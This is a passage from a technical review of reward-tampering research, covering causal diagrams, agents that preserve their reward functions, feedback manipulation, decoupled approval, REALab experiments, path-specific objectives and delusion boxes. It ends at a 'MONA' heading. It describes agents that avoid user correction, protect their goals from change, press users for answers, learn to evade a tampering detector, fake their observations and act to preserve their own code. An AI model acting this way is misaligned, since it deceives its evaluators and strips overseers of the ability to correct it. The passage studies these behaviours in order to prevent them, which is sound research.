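*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) compared reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents that can modify their own code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges possible changes by its current one and makes only those that are strict improvements.

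Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that a reinforcement learner's goal is reward, which is not what humans want. Everitt and colleagues list Dewey among the sources of current-reward-function optimization, but the agent he proposes is somewhat different. It has a probability distribution over utility functions and fixed rules for updating that distribution as it learns. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's proposal, this agent scores each possible future with the distribution it would have in that future, so the utility function used for scoring can change.

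### An agent whose aims change

A current-reward-function agent gets a new objective whenever its reward function changes. In the gridworld, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after the user's correction, several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent.

A time-inconsistency-considering agent (a "considering agent") predicts that the reward function it has at each later step will determine its choice at that step. A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent (an "ignoring agent") plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later choices. Both use their present reward function to score the states they predict, but they can predict different states.

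Suppose an agent has two moves, and its detector counts diamonds. On the first move, it can dig quickly, which yields 2 diamonds but throws dust on the detector, making it count rocks from then on. Or it can dig carefully, which yields 1 diamond and leaves the detector unchanged. On the second move, it can add either 3 diamonds or 3 rocks to the goal area, and it will add whichever the detector then counts. The score is the number of diamonds after the first move plus the number after the second.

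| First move | Diamonds the ignoring agent predicts | Its score | Diamonds the considering agent predicts | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig quickly | 2, then 5 | 7 | 2, then 2 | 4 |
| Dig carefully | 1, then 4 | 5 | 1, then 4 | 5 |

The ignoring agent digs quickly. It expects 5 diamonds but ends with 2 diamonds and 3 rocks, because the altered detector governs its second move. The considering agent digs carefully and ends with 4 diamonds.

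### Why a considering agent preserves its reward function

To draw a considering agent's situation, Everitt and colleagues treat each time step as if a separate agent acted there, with its own reward function. For the agent at step 1, the diagram contains the path

A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁ᴿ).

The first move affects the reward function at step 2, which affects the second move, which affects the final layout. The present reward function then scores that layout. The agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to influence its later reward function, even though that function will not score the layout. In the example, the considering agent has an instrumental control incentive on the later detector. If it dug carefully but the detector ended up as it would after quick digging, its score would fall from 5 to 2.

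Omohundro (2008) made an earlier argument with this structure in *The Basic AI Drives*, claiming that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In his 2008 talk he described an agent that loves books until a malicious agent gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against its original goal, so the book-loving agent has reason to prevent the change. The causal diagram adds the condition that the agent must take account of how a changed function would alter its later choices. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in 2016, when they found that Omohundro's argument works only for an agent that anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function.

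Everitt and colleagues argue in their Claim 2 that, under assumptions set out below, the only instrumental goal a considering agent may have for the implemented reward function is to preserve it. The later reward function then matters to the agent only because it determines the agent's later actions, and those actions best serve the current function if they are optimal according to the current function.

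"Preserve" here refers to behaviour, so the agent can change the code as long as every policy that is optimal for the later function is also optimal for the present one. For example, it could double all its rewards or replace its program with a faster equivalent. It could not safely install a function that always returns 10, because every policy is optimal for that function, including those that bring no diamonds.

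The 2016 paper proves a related theorem for what it calls "realistic" agents, an earlier name for considering agents. If the agent's initial policy is optimal, then every policy it later gives itself will also choose actions that are optimal by the initial utility function. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent installs a policy that would act suboptimally, by the initial utility function, after some observation.
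2. The agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected score.
3. Keeping the old policy would have scored strictly higher, so installing the new one was not optimal.

Hibbard had required a strict gain before an agent would modify itself, which left open whether an equally good policy might include harmful self-modification. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy. It applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a new policy may still be bad in situations that the agent's choices rule out.

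To act as a considering agent, a program has to work backwards from the last step. It finds the best last action for every possible state and reward function. It then finds the best action before that, given what the last action will be, and continues until it reaches the present. To do this, it must predict how each action will change the reward function.

### Why an ignoring agent has no such reason

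An ignoring agent chooses its first move as if it will also choose the second by its present reward function, Θ₁ᴿ. Its objective treats the second move as independent of the later function, Θ₂ᴿ, so Θ₂ᴿ cannot affect the score through that move. Scoring with Θ₁ᴿ already removes the direct path from Θ₂ᴿ to the score. Because no path remains, Everitt and colleagues conclude in Claim 3 that the ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its implemented reward function.

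This approach comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents. Those agents maximise a hypothetical score that leaves out how interruptions will affect their behaviour, so they have no reason to prevent interruptions. As Everitt and colleagues observed in 2016, an agent's world model can still include changes to the agent, even though its objective ignores how those changes affect its later choices.

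The ignoring agent's program is also simpler. It compares whole policies by the states they are expected to produce and scores those states with the present reward function, so it does not need to predict later reward functions or reason backwards from the last move. But because it maximises a hypothetical score, developers may be more constrained in how they train it. Some standard learning algorithms seem to behave like considering agents and others like ignoring agents. The same choice between the two designs arises when an agent's predictive model changes.

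### Three assumptions

The arguments for Claims 2 and 3 rely on arrows that are missing from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state the missing arrows as assumptions:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions, so there is no arrow from any Θₜᴿ to a state.
- **The reward function is uninformative about how states change.** Once the agent knows the current state and its own action, the implemented reward functions give it no further information about the next state. There is no arrow from Θ∗ᴿ to a state.
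- **Reward functions are state-based.** The score that a reward function gives to a time step depends only on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is in force then.

Claim 2 requires all three assumptions, and Claim 3 requires only privacy and state-based rewards. Claim 1 requires none of them, since it is only the claim that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper.

Privacy fails when others can inspect the reward function and react to it. An agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. Omohundro also describes an agent that adds a term valuing retaliation against anyone who harms it, then reveals its new preferences as a deterrent. Privacy can fail without other agents too, as in Omohundro's example of a system whose utility function takes up so much storage that the system would gain by deleting parts it does not expect to use.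 In all these cases the later function affects the world directly, so an ignoring agent also has a reason to change it.

As an example of an informative reward function, suppose one of two tunnels is about to collapse, and the user knows which but the agent does not. If the agent alters its reward function, the user will reset it to penalise digging in the dangerous tunnel. A considering agent may therefore alter the function to learn from the user's reaction which tunnel is dangerous. An ignoring agent gains nothing this way, because it plans as if later reward functions will not affect its later actions. This is why Claim 3 does not require the assumption.

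Omohundro also gives an example in which the reward function is not state-based, though he considers it an unlikely design. In it, a system's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. To maximise this, the system should overwrite the stored function. Scoring with the present function doesn't prevent this, because the present function rewards the change, so an ignoring agent would also overwrite it.

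Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. The privacy assumption seems especially doubtful when developers read an agent's code and use it to decide what to do with the agent. A designer can still use the list of assumptions to ask who can see a particular system's reward function and what they would do if it changed.

### What the agents do in the gridworld

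The gridworld's reward function initially rewards rocks, and both kinds of current-reward-function agent start with that function. The considering agent predicts that if it visits the user, it will later gather diamonds, which its current function penalizes. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. Although it never rewrites its function, it still meets the designers' conditions for tampering because it avoids the user's correction.

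The ignoring agent also plans to gather rocks. In the published layout, it starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below it, so the shortest path to the rocks crosses the user tile. A detour would delay the reward without any benefit that the agent takes into account, so it takes the shortest path, receives the correction and gathers diamonds from then on. It has no reason to visit the parameter tiles.

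| | Standard agent | Considering agent | Ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user | has no need to | yes | no |
| Changes the parameters itself | yes | no | no |
| Collects | rocks and diamonds | rocks | diamonds |
| Goal area, for example | 1 rock, 1 diamond | 2 rocks | 1 diamond |
| Observed reward per step | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended reward per step | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In these examples, the considering agent gets less of the intended reward than the standard agent because it faithfully pursues the wrong reward function. The standard agent gets at least some of the intended reward.

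The ignoring agent's success depends partly on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no more reason to go there than to a parameter tile, and it would keep gathering rocks. By Claim 3, the agent has no reason either to avoid correction or to seek it, so designers who use an ignoring agent have to make sure corrections reach it.

### Protection from accidents and openness to correction

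Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let users change it. In the digging example, if the designers want diamonds, the dust is an accident, and the considering agent is right to avoid it. But suppose the designers wanted rocks all along, and digging quickly brings the agent past a user who corrects the detector. The numbers in the table stay the same. The ignoring agent accepts the correction and delivers 3 rocks, while the considering agent avoids the user and delivers 4 unwanted diamonds. The agent cannot use its present reward function to tell an accident from a correction, because both lead to later choices that score worse under that function.

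The 2016 paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function, as a considering agent does. It also proves that, under the ignoring objective, two policies that differ only in which later policy they install have the same score. An optimal policy may therefore replace itself with a bad one or, in the paper's example, damage its own circuitry. The proof assumes that the agent can install a policy without giving up any other action. If damaging itself would make the ignoring agent lose time or diamonds, it will avoid that loss, but it still gives no weight to the damage to its later choices.

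That verdict rests on how the paper measures performance, which is by the initial utility function, on the assumption that this function captures what the designers want. By that measure, any change that leads to different behaviour can only do harm. In the gridworld the initial function is wrong, so the same measure would count the user's correction as damage. The 2016 paper recognises the problem and lists cases in which preservation is unwelcome:

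- Designers who specified the initial function badly may want to change it, and the agent will resist.
- If an agent is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns, it will have reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.
- If designers make an agent try unfamiliar actions to improve its world model, and this lowers its expected score, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer explores.

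For most practical purposes, the ignoring design seems the better starting point, because designers rarely get a reward function right the first time. They can also protect the function with safeguards such as backups and restricted access, which an ignoring agent has no reason to defeat in order to change its function. A considering agent with a wrong function would have a reason to disable anything its users set up to correct it. The case for the considering design is stronger when the function is well tested and nobody will be available to repair it, as on a distant spacecraft.

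Not everyone accepts that a suitable objective removes the danger. Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of capability, although many others thought such machines would choose not to wirehead. The later theorems do not fully answer him, because they assume an agent that scores the future with its present function. The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call relaxing this second assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn such facts about itself and could get them wrong.

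## Influencing the feedback that trains the evaluator

When people's judgements train the reward function, an agent can affect its reward by affecting those people. Its action changes what they see or how they feel, which changes the feedback they give. The feedback updates the implemented reward function, and the updated function produces the reward. If D₂ stands for the feedback that follows the first move, the path is

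A₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂.

Feedback tampering is inappropriate influence along this path, and it requires no access to code. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

Designers cannot remove the arrow from action to feedback, because people have to see behaviour before they can judge it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the graphical test to scalable oversight in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. In this family of methods, a helper AI advises the person who gives the feedback. The helper may point out an error in a plausible summary or warn of manipulation, which makes the person harder to fool. But the person's preferences still lie on a directed path from behaviour to feedback, so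 the diagram still admits an incentive to manipulate those preferences. It also admits a new incentive to deceive the helper. To remove these incentives, designers have to change how feedback determines the agent's objective.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function R_B is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor function R_D yields 1. Whether the child can steer its own learning depends on how the parents would answer.

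| What the child believes about the answers | Expected reward function, asking the mother | Expected reward function, asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree; "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, each equally likely to say either | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
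| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |

A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) to each reward function R after a complete history hₙ of actions and observations. The expected reward function for that history is the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, every policy leads to the same expected reward function on average. Otherwise it is riggable, as in the bottom row of the table, where the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

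Uninfluenceability is a stricter condition. It requires that the environment already settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the agent's history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a distribution η over reward functions for each environment μ such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ),

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. No such η exists when the parents answer independently. Take the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B without ruling this environment out, so η must give R_B probability 1 there. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so η must also give R_D probability 1 there, which is impossible.

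This stricter condition matters because an agent can exploit a process that is merely unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has probability ½, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

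Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that every possible reward function ranks lower. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, both rank asking the father higher. A child in the bottom row still asks the mother, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make an optimal agent accept a certain loss of this kind.

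They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of environments is large enough. This gives limited reassurance, because the equivalent uninfluenceable process can assign a reward function that nobody recommended. When the parents answer independently, for example, it assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the environment in which both would say "banker".

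### Direct learning

In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward function, which it never observes. It treats feedback as evidence about the intended parameter Θ∗ᴿ, and its reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ∗ᴿ). An example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, designed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person's actions supply the evidence.

The diagram has no arrow into Θ∗ᴿ, so the agent cannot change it. The feedback Dₜ still depends on the agent's actions as well as on Θ∗ᴿ, and a path still leads from the feedback to reward:

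A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

But this path runs through the agent's own second move, so the feedback is useful only for what the agent learns from it. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 4 that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent may have for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The claim adapts the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimization:

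- The feedback is private, with no arrow from any Dₜ to a state. This fails if other people read the feedback and act on it.
- The feedback is uninformative about how states change, with no arrow from Θ∗ᴿ to a state. Otherwise the agent may seek feedback to learn about the world instead of the task.
- Rewards do not depend on the feedback, so there is no arrow from any Dₜ to a reward. This fails if the task is to collect good reviews.

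In the gridworld where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, a direct-learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It has a reason to seek the user's correction, unlike an ignoring agent.

All of this relies on the likelihood, P(Dₜ₊₁ | Θ∗ᴿ, Sₜ, Aₜ), which gives the probability of each possible piece of feedback given what the users might want and what the agent might have done. The agent never observes Θ∗ᴿ, so within the model it cannot learn the likelihood from data, and the designer has to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that users act more or less rationally towards the intended task. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this assumption does not reliably predict feedback from a user whom the agent has manipulated.

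### When the search for information does harm

An incentive to gather information is often welcome because it leads an agent to consult its users early. But Claim 4 does not limit how the agent gets information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate a user.

Suppose an agent must deliver either diamonds or rocks, considers each equally likely to be what the user wants, and scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Under the agent's likelihood model, a user answers correctly 80% of the time when asked calmly and 99% of the time under pressure. The expected score is therefore 0.99 for pressing the user and 0.8 for asking calmly, so the agent presses unless doing so lowers its score by more than 0.19. If a user under pressure will really say anything to end the interrogation, the answer carries no information about what the user wants, and the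 agent scores 0.5 on average.

A correct likelihood would prevent this mistake, but it would not protect the user if pressure did produce better answers. In that case, only a penalty in the reward function could deter the agent. The intended reward function may well penalize the user's distress, but this deters the agent only if it considers such a penalty likely before it starts asking.

A wrong likelihood can also make the agent too sceptical. If the likelihood implies that a genuine correction carries no information, the agent will not learn from it.

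### Counterfactual reward functions

Designers can avoid specifying a likelihood by having the agent maximise the reward function that its users would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour can put its own reward function in the envelope. If the agent must instead maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing so.

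Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most variables. In the actual copy, the agent chooses the actions. In the counterfactual copy, a fixed policy π_safe chooses them, and the users' feedback produces a reward function with parameter Θ̃ₜᴿ. The agent's reward is R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜᴿ), which applies the counterfactual reward function to the actual state.

No path leads from the agent's actual moves to the counterfactual reward function Θ̃ₜᴿ. The agent can still learn something about how its users respond from the implemented reward function Θₜᴿ, but every path from Θₜᴿ to reward passes through the agent's later moves. According to Claim 5, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the implemented reward function is therefore to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Claim 5 requires the same three assumptions as Claim 2.

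In the gridworld, π_safe might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It can learn those responses from experience, provided they work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a 4 × 3 gridworld version of the career example. Entering a parent's square reveals that parent's answer. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the two. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts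 as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal chances | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
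| Always agree, equal chances | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent spends four extra turns asking her, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking for the same reason. The counterfactual agent's advantage in the third row depends on the choice of safe policy, since nothing else in the set-up makes the mother a better authority than the father.

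That choice also determines which corrections the agent accepts. If a user sees the agent trample a flower bed and tells it to stop, the agent may disregard the correction, because the user would never have made it if the agent had followed a safe policy of staying put. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance.

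Everitt and colleagues propose a combination that leaves users more able to correct the agent. The agent uses direct learning or counterfactual rewards, but it ignores how changes to the learning process itself would affect its later choices. Unlike an ignoring agent, it can plan ahead for updates to its reward function, and it has no reason to stop its users from replacing a learning process that turns out badly.

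### Decoupled approval

Direct learning and counterfactual rewards can both require a lot of computation. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that needs only a small change to standard training algorithms. Their agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so at each step the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval.

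Ordinary approval training still rewards tampering, because the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, and that action may have corrupted the rating. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. Under ordinary approval, tampering is rated 10 and working is rated 1. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability p, the ratings for working average 1 + 10p and those for tampering average 10p, so working averages 1 more for any p.

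The proof for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters θ to make highly rated actions more likely, has the same structure. If the supervisor's true rating of the query k in state s is δ(s, k), and the corruption c depends only on the state that the action leads to, the expected update is proportional to

E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π_θ(k | s) ] + E[ c ] · E[ ∇ log π_θ(k | s) ].

The second term factorises because the agent drew the query and the action independently, and it vanishes because the expected gradient of a log-probability is zero. This leaves the update the agent would have received without corruption.

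The result holds only if corruption adds the same amount to every query's rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, those ratings average 10p while ratings of working stay at 1, so training reinforces tampering once p exceeds 0.1. They suspect decoupling may still help as long as such actions remain rare.

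### Tests in REALab

Most simulated environments deliver reward through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulator that stores feedback in physical registers. Each register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. The agent can change its own feedback by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

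Uesato and colleagues used a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent reads ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
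| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The securely trained agent has nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a baseline for accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matches that rate. Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning comes from approval itself. Agents that maximise approval one step at a time do not seek out a register, but they tamper when collecting apples brings them next to one. Decoupling the two approval agents reduces tampering further, from 26% to 12% in one and from 18% to 6% in the other.

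Penalties for tampering can fail if the agent learns to evade the detector. The detector flagged all tampering by a standard agent that was not used in its training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are from 2020 and are averaged over two training runs per agent. The "supervisor" was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. Human supervisors would have to rate actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging results they can see. Later work placed decoupled approval in a more general theory.

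### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate state, meaning any part of the world for which designers cannot easily specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. A user's political opinions are one example, and an implemented reward function is another. A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects along every path except those through the delicate state. If Z is the delicate state and ā is a default action, the score of action a is

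U with the agent's action set to a and Z set to the value it would have had under ā.

The agent's action no longer affects the Z that enters its score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

Designers can estimate the default value of Z by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its present value. Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. Counterfactual reward functions simulate a safe policy, and current-reward-function optimization holds the reward function fixed. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate action from it.

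In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path yields a reward of 1 and the short path yields 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person will stay on the short path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, because the default value for the person's position is now "in the river".

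Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing something. Impact measures "try not to influence", they write, while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". A recommender with an impact penalty still has an incentive to control its users' preferences, because it gains by keeping them at the baseline. It might hide material that would give someone a new interest. With a path-specific objective, the recommender gains nothing by changing or preserving users' preferences.

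The objective does not stop the agent from changing preferences as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Earlier designs depend on the same requirement, although their designers had not acknowledged it. In a simulated recommender system where users grow more interested in whatever they see, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations moved preferences somewhat.

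The method also needs a causal model of the delicate state. Experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the delicate state would have developed. When the delicate state is a person's preferences, designers have to predict how those preferences would have changed without the agent's influence.

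## Falsifying the evaluator's observations

An agent that leaves the reward function and its training alone can still raise its score by controlling the observations the reward function receives. Ring and Orseau (2011) study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's inputs and can replace any observation with another. As part of each action, the agent chooses a program d for the box, and then receives d(o) in place of each observation o from the world. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged.

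Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Can it still see the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward signal, which is one part of each observation | yes, to set the reward to its maximum | yes, because it only needs to falsify the reward |
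| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | yes, to produce observations that satisfy the goal | no |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | yes, to produce a predictable sequence | no |
| Knowledge-seeking | what it learns about its environment | not consistently | yes |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives probability p to its world containing a delusion box, and that in such a world it would get an average reward of r̄, out of a maximum of 1, by leaving the box alone. Using the box has an expected value of at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box always gave the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

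p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is ½, it must be about 67% sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent may need much weaker evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real task takes six steps and the box can produce satisfying observations in three, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2³⁻⁶, or 1/8.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the delusion box because it learns nothing new about the world from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. But most designers want an agent to pursue something other than knowledge, so this agent is not a general remedy.

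Scoring the future with the present reward function does not help either. Ring and Orseau note that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use the delusion box, because its unchanged utility function gives the false observations a high score. Hibbard (2013) proposes basing the score on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*).

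### A diagram with a changeable observation function

Everitt and colleagues represent the problem by adding an observation function to the diagram, with a parameter Θₜᴼ that can change over time. The observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜᴼ),

and the reward function computes the reward from Oₜ, possibly together with earlier observations and actions. The agent's first move can now affect the next reward along two paths:

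- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes the world and the observation reflects the change.
- A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes how the world appears.

Because of the second path, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its observations. Both paths pass through the observation O₂, so a designer who stops the reward from depending on it also removes the legitimate path.

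The observation function is also harder to hold at its present setting than the reward function, which current-reward-function optimization holds fixed. A reward function is a program that takes data as input, so an agent can run it on any data. The observation function takes a state of the world as input, so to apply it to an imagined future, the agent would need to know how its sensors respond to every relevant feature of that future.

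Whether an action counts as observation tampering depends on what S stands for. The test refers to task-relevant facts, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area. If the agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, an empty goal area now produces an image of a diamond, so the observation function has changed relative to those facts. If S were instead the complete state of the world, including the picture, the test would miss this tampering, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it and its relation to S has not changed.

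One can test the relation by asking whether changing a relevant feature would change the observation. Removing a real diamond from the goal area would change the camera's image, unless a picture covered the lens.

A version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld illustrates the incentive. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond somewhere in the agent's view, and another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which appears to be full of them, so it never has to push the real diamond.

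### Shared and separate sensors

In this gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so faking the camera's observations also hides the true state of the world from the agent. This weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to choose its later moves. In the diagram, the observation affects the present reward directly and later rewards through the agent's next action.

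Sharing a camera with the agent protects the evaluator more when the agent loses more by blinding itself. Suppose honest digging scores 1 and taping a picture to the lens scores 10, but an agent with a taped lens falls down a shaft with probability q and then scores 0. The expected score for taping is 10(1 − q), so the agent tapes the lens unless q is at least 0.9. If the agent has a second camera of its own, it can avoid the shaft, and taping scores the full 10. Separate sensors therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper. In the gridworld, sharing does not help much, because an agent that remembers the way to the goal area has little need to see.

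An agent may also be able to falsify only the part of a shared observation that affects its score. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent does this when it replaces the reward signal and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged.

That ability matters more when the agent can be destroyed. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 can still watch for threats, and it can lose that reward only if something changes the agent. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

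The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs true observations to stay safe and false ones to satisfy its goal. Ring and Orseau suggest it might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. In that case, the shared sensor only delays the tampering. Alternatively, the agent might pursue its real goal if that is not too dangerous.

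### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A reward function whose only input is the latest image cannot distinguish a diamond from a good picture of one. But its input could also include the agent's past actions, and these would include the visit to the tile that adds fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues use this idea to prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Such a policy prescribes exactly one action for each history of observations and actions, so a reward function with access to the full history can check whether the agent has followed it. The function rewards the agent until its first deviation from the policy and never again after that. The agent gains nothing by tampering, because any tampering action that the policy does not prescribe ends its reward. In the gridworld, this function would reward the agent only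 for taking one step up, moving right until the diamond is in place, and then stopping.

To write this reward function, however, designers must already know a policy that does the task, and they could program the agent to follow that policy instead. Designers usually want a reward function that recognises a finished task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. That is difficult when the agent can influence how the finished task looks. A reliable policy also may not exist, because in an unknown or partly random environment, a policy can succeed only if the agent's observations reveal enough about the task.

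History-based rewards do not prevent an agent from tampering with the reward function, because once the agent replaces that function, the original can no longer be used to withhold reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based rewards with designs that protect the reward function, such as current-reward-function optimization.

### MONA

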